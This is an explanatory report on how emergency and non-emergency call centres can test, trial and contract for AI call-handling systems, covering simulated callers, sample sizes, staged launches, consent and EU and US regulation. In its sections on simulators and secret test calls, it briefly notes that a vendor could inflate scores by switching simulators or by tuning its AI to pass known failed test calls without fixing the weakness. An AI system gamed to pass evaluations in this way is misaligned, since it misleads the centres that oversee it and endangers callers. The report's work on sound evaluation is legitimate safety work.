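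The centre should rank these failures by the worst harm they could plausibly cause, then by how likely someone is to notice in time. The unasked question ranks first because the call then looks like an ordinary noise complaint, which nobody has a reason to check. A failed transfer could do as much harm, but software can detect it. A wrong flat number in a complaint about music ranks far lower, because an officer can ring back. Before launch, the centre has little evidence of how often each failure happens, so it shouldn't rank a deadly one lower because it seems rare.

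### What each kind of test call can show

Centres can use four kinds of test material.

| Material | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Written scenarios | Checking whether the AI applies the protocol to known facts | They contain no voice, and usually include answers the AI should have had to ask for |
| Replayed recordings | Testing speech recognition, and AI that only listens | The caller can't answer a new question |
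| Actors | Testing a whole conversation | Each call takes a person's time, so there are few of them |
| AI-simulated callers | Testing thousands of conversations, or hundreds at once | They may be easier to deal with than real people |

Written scenarios cost little to produce, and their writers can set the right answer in advance. The ALLMTS results show the danger of relying on them, because each scenario included the details needed to answer one guideline question.

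Recordings contain the panic, noise and bad lines that scenarios leave out. A centre can use them to test an AI that, like Copenhagen's, only listens to a call-taker, because its output doesn't have to change what anyone says next. But recordings can't test an AI's interview with a caller. If the call-taker asked where the patient was and the AI would have asked whether he was breathing, the caller's next words answer the wrong question. Testers can play the recording up to that point and judge whether the AI chose a good question, but they can't find out how the caller would have answered.

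Actors can answer whatever the AI asks. For *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling* (2008), Derkx, Rethans and colleagues had actors make 357 calls to 17 out-of-hours medical centres in the Netherlands. Nearly all the country's centres had given permission, but the researchers didn't tell them which 17 they had chosen, and none of the 17 noticed an actor. Six of the seven cases formed pairs that differed in a single answer, which the actor gave only if asked. That answer determined whether the patient needed to see someone the same evening.

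| Case | Answer that made it urgent | Correct when harmless | Correct when urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult with a nosebleed | Several new bruises | 96% | 2% |
| Adult with a fever | Antimalarial drugs taken irregularly | 94% | 22% |
| Child who is vomiting | A head injury that afternoon | 96% | 2% |

The staff asked only 21% of the questions that a panel of doctors considered obligatory. They chose the right level of care in 58% of calls across all seven cases. Advising every caller to stay at home would have been right 57% of the time, because that was enough in four of the seven cases.

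The study's error rates don't apply to 911 calls because it left out patients who needed immediate care, whom staff tend to recognise more reliably. But 911 centres can still use its method. An AI that guesses from the opening complaint will treat both callers in a pair alike, so a centre could require the AI to handle both calls correctly to pass a pair.

The choice of test calls can also change how well the same kind of service appears to perform. Lake, Georgiou and colleagues (2017), in *The quality, safety and governance of telephone triage and advice services*, describe a review in which studies with simulated patients found inadequate advice, while studies of real patients found that most got appropriate advice. Both findings could be true if most real callers have minor problems and researchers simulate harder ones. A fair comparison between an AI and a centre's staff therefore has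 to use the same calls for both.

### How realistic simulated callers are

*DispatchMAS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) simulated emergency calls in text, with one language model playing the caller and another the dispatcher. The simulation covered 32 medical complaints and six kinds of caller, including patients, relatives, bystanders and people who spoke little of the dispatcher's language. The team based the cases on hospital records and used five real 911 transcripts to make the callers' language more natural.

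Four physicians rated 100 of these calls. The AI dispatcher gave advice in 91% of them, contacted the appropriate other service in 94% and told the caller to ring back if necessary in 97%. Li and colleagues concluded that the simulation had "high fidelity", but the physicians answered questions only about the dispatcher, not about how lifelike the callers were.

The evidence about the callers comes from software that classified the emotion in their words and found fear in 31% and sadness in 25%. This suggests that their wording expressed distress, but doesn't show that they behaved like distressed people. The two models also drew on the same medical knowledge base, so the caller may have described symptoms in terms that suited the dispatcher. The study reports that background noise and extreme emotion could not be reproduced. DispatchMAS could help a centre generate varied cases, but a good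 score on it is weak evidence that an AI can interview the public.

*Sim911* (Chen, Chason and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulator built from 11,841 recorded calls to train staff at Nashville's emergency centre. Users rated its realism at 4.5 out of 5, though only ten people answered the survey and six of them were training officers. One user reported that a simulated child refused to do anything until his mother arrived.

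*Empowering 9-1-1 Calltaking Training with Generative AI* (Chen and Ma, 2026) describes a later version that speaks to trainees through ordinary telephone equipment. In six months, 190 people used it for 1,120 sessions. The developers first focused on covering more types of incident, but the centre's staff found that variety among callers mattered more. A heart attack reported by a calm native speaker requires different skills from one reported by someone panicking in a second language.

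A simulator needs to be more realistic for approving an AI than for training call-takers, because an instructor can correct a trainee misled by an unrealistic caller. A centre that tested an AI this way would also face disputes over whether the AI or the simulator caused a failure. In Nashville, 28% of the errors that trainees blamed on the software were their own. Quality staff there settled these disputes by checking the recordings and logs, and they could do the same when a vendor blames the simulated caller.

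*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 user simulators on the same 165 customer-service tasks, carried out by text with an AI agent. The simulators volunteered complete information early and rarely pushed back when the agent made a mistake, so the agent succeeded more often with them than with people. Simulators that used more capable models were not reliably more realistic.

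That bias would be dangerous on an emergency line. If the simulated caller immediately says that the patient isn't breathing, the test can't show whether the AI would have asked. Testers should therefore give the simulator the rule that the Dutch actors followed, which was to reveal certain facts only when asked.

The choice of simulator also affects test results. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept the agent the same and changed only the model playing the customer, which moved the agent's success rate from 67% to 76%. A vendor could raise its score this much by switching simulators, without improving its product.

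In *VAmoS Part Deux*, Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 voice systems on simulated calls about energy bills, and the best completed 44.7% of them. A television in the background cut the average completion rate from 38.7% to 8.6%. The simulated callers often accepted wrong results because they could hear what the agent said but not see what it had done. On an emergency line, a simulated caller might accept "I'm connecting you now" when no transfer had begun, so testers should use the telephone switch's records, rather than the caller's response, to determine whether the call was transferred.

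The benchmark *τ-Voice* (2026) adds noise, accents and interruptions separately before combining them, so testers can see which one causes a failure. Another benchmark, *EVA-Bench* (2026), checks that the simulated caller followed its instructions before scoring the agent, and reruns the call if it didn't. A centre that copies this check should still review the discarded calls, in case the AI's confusing questions caused the caller to depart from its instructions.

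Even with these precautions, the centre should have actors perform a sample of the same scripts. If the AI does much better with simulated callers than with actors, the simulated results are too optimistic.

### Deciding what the right answer was

When the caller is an actor or a simulation, the script's writer can set the right answer in advance. For a recording, the centre can ask an expert panel for the right answer or find out what happened to the patient. Patient outcomes share the problems of any reference standard in dispatch, and judging the AI by them can also be unfair. For example, a man who mentions only a sore shoulder may be having a heart attack that no reasonable question would have revealed. The centre should therefore record both what was wrong with the patient and what a careful call-taker should have done.

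Experts often disagree about the second of these. *From Days to Minutes* (Kim, Kung and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent that reviews blood pressure, oxygen and weight readings from patients at home and assigns one of four levels of urgency. Three clinicians from a group of six graded each of 500 readings, and each clinician's median time per reading was between 7 and 28 seconds. All three agreed on only 42.8% of the readings.

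The study took the three clinicians' majority grade as the right answer, and by that standard the agent recognised 23 of 24 emergencies. The study understandably left out 33 readings that had no majority because each clinician had chosen a different level, but this removed some of the hardest cases from the test.

Kim and colleagues also compared the agent with individual clinicians. They scored each clinician against the other two who had graded the same reading, whenever those two agreed. The clinicians recognised the emergency in 24 of 40 comparisons, and the agent in 39. But the 40 comparisons came from 24 readings, and the counts imply that the clinicians were unanimous about only eight of these. In each of the other 16, the clinician who disagreed counted as having missed an emergency. The agent therefore agreed with pairs of clinicians more often than a third clinician did, but the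 study can't show who was right because it did not follow up the patients.

For the study, two physicians also reviewed the agent's most extreme escalations, 17 readings it had placed at least two levels above the majority. Working separately, one physician agreed with the majority in two cases and the other in one. After discussion, they agreed with the majority in none. In six of the 17, their final grade was still below the agent's, but the study counted these as "debatable" rather than over-triage.

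This review may have made the agent look better than a neutral review would have. The physicians could see the agent's full reasoning and the original grades, which may have swayed them. They reviewed none of the 38 readings that the agent had rated less urgent than the majority did, so they could clear it of over-triage but couldn't find dangerous under-triage. The company that runs the agent also paid for the study.

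A centre can use the same idea with better safeguards. Its reviewers should judge each call before seeing any grade and compare the competing grades without knowing which came from the AI. They should examine serious disagreements in both directions, along with a random sample of calls on which the AI and the panel agreed, because both may have made the same mistake.

### How many emergencies a test needs

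Even a perfect score is weak evidence that an AI rarely misses emergencies if the test contains few of them. If an AI misses a share p of emergencies, the chance that it misses none of n emergencies is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. So if testers see no misses in n emergencies, they can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below about 3/n.

Drug researchers use this "rule of three" when nobody in a trial has suffered a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. The same question applies to a vendor that reports no missed emergencies, because it may never have checked the calls its AI did not escalate.

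To show that an AI misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 emergencies, a centre must test it on about 3,000 emergency calls without a miss. If 3% of calls are emergencies, finding that many would take about 100,000 calls. The invented line with 1,000 calls a day would take 100 days to receive them, and someone would have to identify the emergencies.

A single miss doesn't make the target impossible to prove, but it raises the number of calls needed.

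| Misses in the test | Emergencies needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | about 6,300 |
| 3 | about 7,800 |

The centre should choose the size of the test beforehand, because the 95% confidence level no longer holds if it can keep adding calls until the results look good. A good AI can also fail by bad luck. One that misses 1 emergency in 3,000 on average meets the target comfortably, but it has a 63% chance of missing at least one in a test of 3,000. A larger test that allows a few misses is less likely to fail a good AI.

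A target of 1 in 1,000 is less harsh than it may seem, because the AI on a non-emergency line has an easier task than call-takers, who miss about one in five cardiac arrests. It only has to recognise that a call may be urgent and pass it on, without identifying the cause. A centre could accept a limit of 1 in 100 for less serious emergencies. Showing that the AI meets it would take about 300 calls without a miss.

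The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for age and sex. If 60 of the 3,000 emergency callers spoke Spanish and the AI missed none of their emergencies, the test would show only that it misses fewer than 1 in 20 emergencies among Spanish speakers.

All of this assumes that the calls are independent and resemble those the line will receive. Playing 30 scripts 100 times each doesn't give 3,000 independent calls, and 3,000 simulated calls can establish a miss rate only for the simulator's callers.

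Centres can save time by using an enriched test set, which contains a much larger share of emergencies than the line normally receives. They might combine 3,000 emergencies from past records with 3,000 ordinary calls. This is a sensible way to estimate sensitivity and specificity, but it doesn't directly measure how often alerts will be right or how many transfers staff will receive. The cautious AI from the earlier example, with 99% sensitivity and 80% specificity, would have a positive predictive value of 83% on this set instead of 13%.

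The centre can correct for this if it knows the true share of emergencies on its line. Past records mostly contain emergencies that somebody recognised, so the set may leave out the confusing calls that staff also missed, and this bias is harder to correct. Matching calls with hospital and death records would recover some of these calls.

### A scorecard instead of one accuracy figure

Accuracy can be higher for the more dangerous system. On a line where 3% of calls are emergencies, an AI that never transfers anyone is 97% accurate. An AI with 99% sensitivity and 80% specificity is only 81% accurate, because its needless transfers count as errors. Accuracy also gives a missed cardiac arrest the same weight as a misfiled parking complaint.

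A centre should therefore set a separate limit for each of the following measures before testing starts, and not let a good result on one make up for a failure on another.

| Measure | What testers should record |
|---|---|
| Misses by severity | Missed emergencies at each level of harm, with the number tested and the upper limit |
| Time to transfer | Seconds from the first danger sign to a person speaking, including the slowest calls |
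| Failed transfers | Calls that dropped, reached voicemail or arrived without a location |
| Results by caller group | Misses and needless transfers by language, accent, age and disability |
| Behaviour under overload | All of the above during a surge, with no call-taker free |
| Repeatability | Calls whose result changes between runs or after a model update |

Tests should also set an overall limit on needless transfers, because otherwise an AI could pass by transferring every caller. *Identifying performance indicators to measure overall performance of telephone triage* describes safe and efficient triage as keeping under-triage to a minimum and over-triage acceptably low.

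Centres should use real people wherever possible to measure how well an AI serves different groups of callers. In tests by Seshadri and colleagues, the agent succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was 19 percentage points. Simulated users also predicted results less accurately for AAVE speakers, so a centre that relied on them could overlook the callers its AI serves worst.

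Testers also have to use language as callers use it. *LLMs in the Real World* (Court, Downing and Elsner, 2026) describes a visit to a 911 centre in Ohio that uses AI to translate text messages in 55 languages. The supplier had given the centre no evaluation data. The system was designed to handle only formal Arabic, which people rarely use in text messages, and it recognised Nepali only in its traditional script, although most local Nepali speakers text in the Latin alphabet. A test set of textbook sentences would have missed both problems.

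Simulated callers are especially useful for testing overload, because software can place hundreds of calls at once. Testers can recreate the surge of calls during a storm, occupy every call-taker and see whether the AI slows down, drops calls or stops transferring people. The callers don't have to be very lifelike for this.

To test repeatability, the centre should run the same calls several times. The agent that Kim and colleagues tested gave the same grade in all five runs for 83 of 100 readings, so the other 17 grades depended partly on chance. After a model update, testers should compare the results call by call. If the old and new versions each miss five emergencies, the totals are the same, but the new version may be missing five that the old one caught.

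The centre should also keep some test calls secret from the vendor. Once the vendor has seen a call that its AI failed, it can make the AI pass that call without fixing the underlying weakness. The centre will therefore need new calls to test each major update, including variations on the ones the AI failed before.

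## Trials on live calls and the conditions for launch

Tests on recordings and actors can't show how an AI handles a centre's real callers, or how staff behave once they work beside it. A centre can learn both at low risk by starting with a silent run, then moving to supervised use and a limited launch before expanding the service.

The limits in this table are invented for the non-emergency line in the earlier examples. That line receives 1,000 calls a day, 30 of them emergencies, and its AI should miss about 1 emergency in 100.

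| Step | Calls | Go on if | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent run | Every call for 8 weeks (about 1,680 emergencies) | The AI misses at most 23 emergencies | The AI disturbs the phone system, or call-takers can see its output |
| Supervised use | 150 calls a day for 4 weeks (about 126 emergencies) | Listeners have to rescue at most 3 emergencies | A listener can't take over a call |
| Limited launch | Weekday mornings for 12 weeks (about 360 emergencies) | The AI misses at most 7 emergencies | Misses reach an early limit, someone comes to serious harm after the AI kept their call, or a transfer fails unnoticed |
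| Expansion | One new block of hours at a time | Each block meets the conditions of the limited launch | As for the limited launch |

### What each step adds

In a silent run, the AI processes live calls while staff handle them as usual and see none of its output. The run includes every incoming call, even unusual ones that nobody would have thought to put in a test set. It also shows whether the computers can keep up with live calls, which Copenhagen's computers could not do.

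The limit is 23 misses because an AI that missed 1 in 50 emergencies would miss about 34 of the 1,680, and would have less than a 5% chance of missing 23 or fewer. An AI that missed 1 in 100 would still fail about 6% of the time by chance. If 3 of the 30 daily emergencies are immediately life-threatening, eight weeks will include only 168 of those. Missing none of them would show only that the AI misses fewer than 1 in 56, so the centre still needs the larger set of past emergencies from its offline tests.

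Hiding the AI's output from call-takers creates an ethical problem when the AI detects an emergency that the call-taker has missed. A reviewer outside the control room could see the strongest alerts and step in if the call ends without a suitable response. The centre could still score the call-taker's original decision, because the reviewer would act only after the call.

Supervised use tests how the AI questions people, which a silent run or a replayed recording can't do. The AI answers a call only when a trained listener is free to follow it and can take over with one key. The centre learns whether callers understand the questions, talk over the AI or hang up. This step includes so few emergencies that it gives little evidence about the miss rate. An AI that missed 1 in 20 emergencies would still have about a 13% chance of passing.

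The listeners need testing too. If the AI works as expected, they will have to step in for about one emergency in every 4,200 calls, and people easily lose concentration when they have so little to do. The centre can mix in 30 calls made by actors, with the AI set to ignore a danger sign in each. If the listeners catch all 30 mistakes, the centre can be 95% confident that they would miss fewer than 1 in 10 mistakes of this kind.

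A limited launch shows how the AI performs when no staff are listening in. It is better to limit the launch by time of day than by the subject of the call, because the phone system can enforce set hours. Weekday mornings are a sensible start because call-takers are usually free to accept transfers. Of the 200 calls the AI answers each morning, it would handle about 155 without a transfer, and a dispatcher should read the record of each of these within 15 minutes. At two minutes a record, that takes about five hours of staff time a day.

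The centre shouldn't wait 12 weeks to act on a bad result. The next table gives limits for acting earlier, with the chance that an AI would reach each one.

| Emergencies so far | Stop if misses reach | Chance if the AI misses 1 in 100 | Chance if it misses 1 in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3 | 2% | 58% |
| 180 | 5 | 4% | 95% |
| 360 | 8 | 3% | over 99% |

Together these limits would wrongly stop a good AI at most 9% of the time, which is low enough to accept in order to catch a bad one early. Any shift supervisor should be able to stop the AI without asking permission. It should restart only after the centre knows what went wrong and the medical director approves.

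Expansion brings different callers and busier shifts. Success at ten on a Tuesday morning is weak evidence of how the system will perform on Saturday night, when more callers may be drunk or in danger at home and fewer call-takers are free. A new task, such as taking theft reports, should go back to supervised use because it brings new questions. These stages protect callers only if the centre has decided beforehand what would make it stop.

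### Testing the AI and its staff together

An AI can keep transferring the same share of emergencies while the service as a whole gets worse. Suppose 100 people ring the line about a cardiac arrest. The AI transfers 99 of them, and call-takers recognise 79% of those arrests, or about 78. Seven in eight transfers on this line are needless, so call-takers may come to expect trivial calls. If their recognition rate fell to 70%, they would recognise only about 69 arrests, even though the AI still transferred 99.

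In Copenhagen, by contrast, the AI recognised more cardiac arrests than the call-takers did, but showing them its alerts changed little. A trial should therefore measure the help callers get, such as the share of emergencies in which a person starts to act on the problem within two minutes of the first ring. This share falls when the AI misses an emergency or when a caller gives up in the queue under the old arrangement.

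Comparing results before and after launch is easy but unreliable, because centres often hire staff or change their shifts at the same time. A centre can avoid this problem by randomly assigning which calls or shifts use the AI, and a group of centres can randomly assign which centres use it.

Assigning each call separately gives the most information per call. It works well for alerts, as in Copenhagen, though call-takers may learn from the alerts they see and do better on calls without them. It works less well for an AI that answers callers, because each call the AI settles shortens the queue for everyone else. Callers assigned to a person therefore benefit too, and the comparison understates the AI's effect.

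Switching the AI on for some shifts and off for others captures its effect on the queue. The centre should balance the assignment so that both groups include similar days and hours, and leave out the first half hour of each shift, when staff are still clearing the previous shift's calls. This design needs more calls, because calls in the same shift share the same staff, weather and backlog. The number required grows by a factor of:

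1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of calls in each shift, and r measures how alike the results of calls in the same shift are, from 0 (no more alike than calls from different shifts) to 1 (identical). With 300 calls in a shift and an r of only 0.01, the trial needs about four times as many calls.

Assigning whole centres also captures changes in training, hiring and habits, which take months to appear. But if each centre contributes 30,000 calls, even a correlation (r) of 0.001 between the outcomes of calls at the same centre multiplies the number of calls needed by 31. A regional trial could give every centre the AI eventually and choose the starting dates at random, so that each centre can also be compared with its own earlier results.

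### Consent when there is no other number to ring

Someone with an emergency can't choose another 911 centre. A man whose wife is choking is also in no position to weigh up a research proposal, and asking for his consent would delay her treatment. A centre therefore needs ways to respect callers other than asking for their consent.

A silent run affects callers' privacy but not the help they get. The centre should announce the run in advance, which Seattle's fire department did not do with its AI. The centre should also say how long it will keep the data, and bar the supplier from using the calls for anything else without permission.

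An AI that speaks to callers should tell them it is an AI and let them ask for a person. The AI Act's transparency rules, which cover AI that talks to people, have applied in the EU since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The AI should word its announcement neutrally in case someone dangerous is listening.

Random assignment is fair only while informed people disagree about which arrangement is safer. An ethics committee independent of the centre and the supplier should approve the trial, and the centre should let residents opt out beforehand by registering their phone numbers. This won't cover someone who calls from a borrowed phone, but it lets people decide while they can think about it. If early results show that one group is coming to more harm, the trial should end, even if the supplier wants more data.

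### Finding missed emergencies after launch

The calls that most need tracking are those that never reach a call-taker, including calls the AI closes, calls it redirects to a web page or another agency, and calls in which the caller hangs up on it. In Monterey County, California, the AI resolved 2,920 calls without a call-taker in April 2024, according to NTIA. Transfers to outside services, such as Seattle's nurse line, need the same tracking.

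Repeat calls are the quickest way to find calls the AI may have mishandled. After the AI handles a call, software can list any 911 call within 24 hours that involves the same phone number or address. Many will be harmless, such as a second complaint about the same party, but a dispatcher can sort a day's list in minutes. This method misses people who went to the hospital by car or became unable to call.

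Ambulance, hospital and death records can reveal some of those cases, though the records may arrive weeks later. The centre has to arrange lawful access to them before launch. It also has to match them by name and address as well as phone number, because the caller is often not the patient. For police and fire emergencies, the centre has to search incident reports instead.

Comparing the two lists also gives a rough estimate of how many missed emergencies are on neither. Suppose that repeat calls reveal 12 missed emergencies in a year and later records reveal 10, with 6 on both lists. The records caught half of the misses that the repeat calls revealed. If the two methods are independent, the records caught about half of all misses, so the total is about 20. The centre has found 16, so about 4 are on neither list. The true number is probably higher, because very ill people are more likely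 to appear on both lists.

Random review can find misses that left no trace elsewhere, but only if the sample is large. National standards call for centres to review at least 2% of 911 calls each year, according to Buono (2026). For Monterey's 2,920 calls, that would be 58. If reviewers found no missed emergencies in those 58, there could still be about 150 among all 2,920. If they reviewed 300 and found none, there could still be about 29.

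AI can help centres review more calls. Buono reports that Long Beach, California, planned to use software from GovWorx to check all of its roughly 600,000 annual 911 calls. But a reviewing AI may make the same mistakes as the AI that took the call, so people should also review a random sample of the calls it passed. The centre should also ring some callers back the next day, because the recording may lack important details that nobody asked about.

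A centre that budgets only for the AI subscription may not be able to afford these safety checks. Monterey's director told NTIA that the AI cost $1,000 a month or less. Having staff spend two minutes on each of the 2,920 calls would take 97 hours, or about $2,900 at a hypothetical wage of $30 an hour.

### What the law and official guidance require

The EU's AI Act classifies AI as high-risk if it is intended to evaluate or classify emergency calls, dispatch emergency services or set their priorities. It requires suppliers of these systems to manage risks, document the system, build in logging and human oversight, and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. The Act does not set a maximum rate of missed emergencies or require a silent run, so centres must still choose their own limits.

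Those duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. The law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. If a triage system is a medical device that needs an outside assessment, it falls under the rules for regulated products, which apply from 2 August 2028.

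Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. A public centre that installs an AI in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before the duties apply. The centre could avoid that gap by writing the duties into the contract.

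The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) classifies an AI as high-risk if it ranks 112 calls by urgency, helps the call-taker by listening for signs of a life-threatening emergency, or picks out urgent calls in a queue. The last two uses are high-risk even though a person makes the final decision. By this reading, the alerts in Copenhagen would be high-risk. A supplier can't avoid the high-risk classification just by requiring human intervention, as heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms* reports. Software that transcribes a call and highlights keywords falls outside the category, as long as it doesn't evaluate or classify the call.

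The draft guidelines give no example of an AI on an ordinary non-emergency line. They suggest borrowing the definition of an emergency communication from EU telecoms law, which is based on the caller's aim of getting emergency help. A supplier could argue that a man reporting a scraped van has no such aim. But an AI on that line has to work out which callers do need emergency help, which is close to what the queue-sorting software does. Even the final guidelines won't settle the point conclusively, because they will be non-binding, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*.

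AI that reviews finished calls can also be high-risk, because the draft's high-risk category includes AI that evaluates workers' performance. The draft gives the example of ratings that feed directly into employee files. Software that scores call-takers could therefore qualify even if it never affects a live call.

American rules require less. The Maryland General Assembly's *3–1–1 Systems* (2026), which took effect on 1 July, sets up AI voice systems for 311, the number for local government services. The AI must be able to transfer callers to 911 and to the 988 crisis line, work in several languages, and have clear rules for passing complex requests to a person. An oversight board chooses the supplier and sets the criteria for evaluating the programme, but the law itself requires no safety test before launch.

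The Maryland law also relies on weak evidence after launch. The supplier must analyse the AI's accuracy from users' feedback and investigate answers that users report as wrong, but a caller who wrongly believes that help is coming has no reason to complain. The board must report how many calls went to 911, though a low number could mean few emergencies or many missed ones.

A stricter California bill, SB 833, would have required state agencies that run critical infrastructure, including emergency services, to have a person monitor AI in real time and approve its actions, according to the California State Assembly. A committee held the bill on 13 August 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 833*. The bill would not have covered most 911 centres, because cities and counties run them.

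Professional bodies offer little that a centre could use as a launch test. In October 2025, APCO, an American association for public safety communications, announced a standard on integrating AI into emergency centres. According to APCO International's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Communications*, a working group is still developing it and will cover training, cybersecurity, ethics and implementation. APCO also has a partnership to put its protocols into a GovWorx product, so it should explain how it keeps that partnership separate from its work on the standard. NENA does not appear to have published a standard on AI.

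Government guidance lists what American centres should examine but doesn't define an acceptable result. CISA asks for significant evaluation of how AI affects a centre's operations, links with other systems, security and resilience. NASEMSO's *Artificial Intelligence Use In EMS* (2025), from the association of state ambulance officials, urges caution because adoption is at an early stage.

The European Emergency Number Association (EENA, 2024) tested products from four suppliers with emergency centres in eight countries. Its *AI Special Project Final Report* recommends designing AI for the poor audio and strict data security of emergency centres, and warns that some products need adjusting before deployment. This supports a silent run on a centre's own calls, but the buyer still has to choose the pass mark.

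England's health service has one clinical safety standard for suppliers of health software (DCB0129) and another for the organisations that deploy it (DCB0160). Both require a hazard log and a safety case, prepared under a qualified clinician, so an ambulance service can't rely on the supplier's paperwork alone. The service also has to judge for itself how much risk is acceptable. The standards don't cover police or fire calls.

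### What to put in the contract

With so much left to the buyer, the contract often decides whether a centre can run the checks described above. Four terms matter most.

**Access to logs.** The centre should hold its own copy of each call's audio, transcript, AI decisions, transfer times and software version. A monthly dashboard isn't enough, because the supplier decides what appears on it. The centre should also be free to publish its results. If the supplier wants to train its models on the calls, the contract should specify which calls it can use, for what purpose and for how long.

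**Notice of changes.** The supplier should give 30 days' notice before changing the model, its instructions or the speech recogniser, and let the centre run its secret test calls on the new version before it takes live calls. An urgent security fix can go in sooner, but the centre should be able to return to the old version if the fix makes triage worse. A supplier that rents its language model from another company needs matching terms with that company, or it may be unable to meet these conditions.

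**Incident reports.** The supplier should have 24 hours to report any failure that could have delayed help, including failures at other centres. GovWorx says about 250 other centres use its software, according to Buono. All of them could learn from an emergency missed at one centre, but only if the supplier has to tell them about it.

Staff should be able to turn the AI off at any hour without the supplier's help, and the centre should pay no penalty for doing so. The price shouldn't depend on how many calls the AI handles without staff, since that would reward the supplier for transferring fewer callers. The centre also has to keep enough call-takers to manage without the AI. If it has cut those jobs, its managers may feel unable to switch the AI off even when they know it is missing emergencies.
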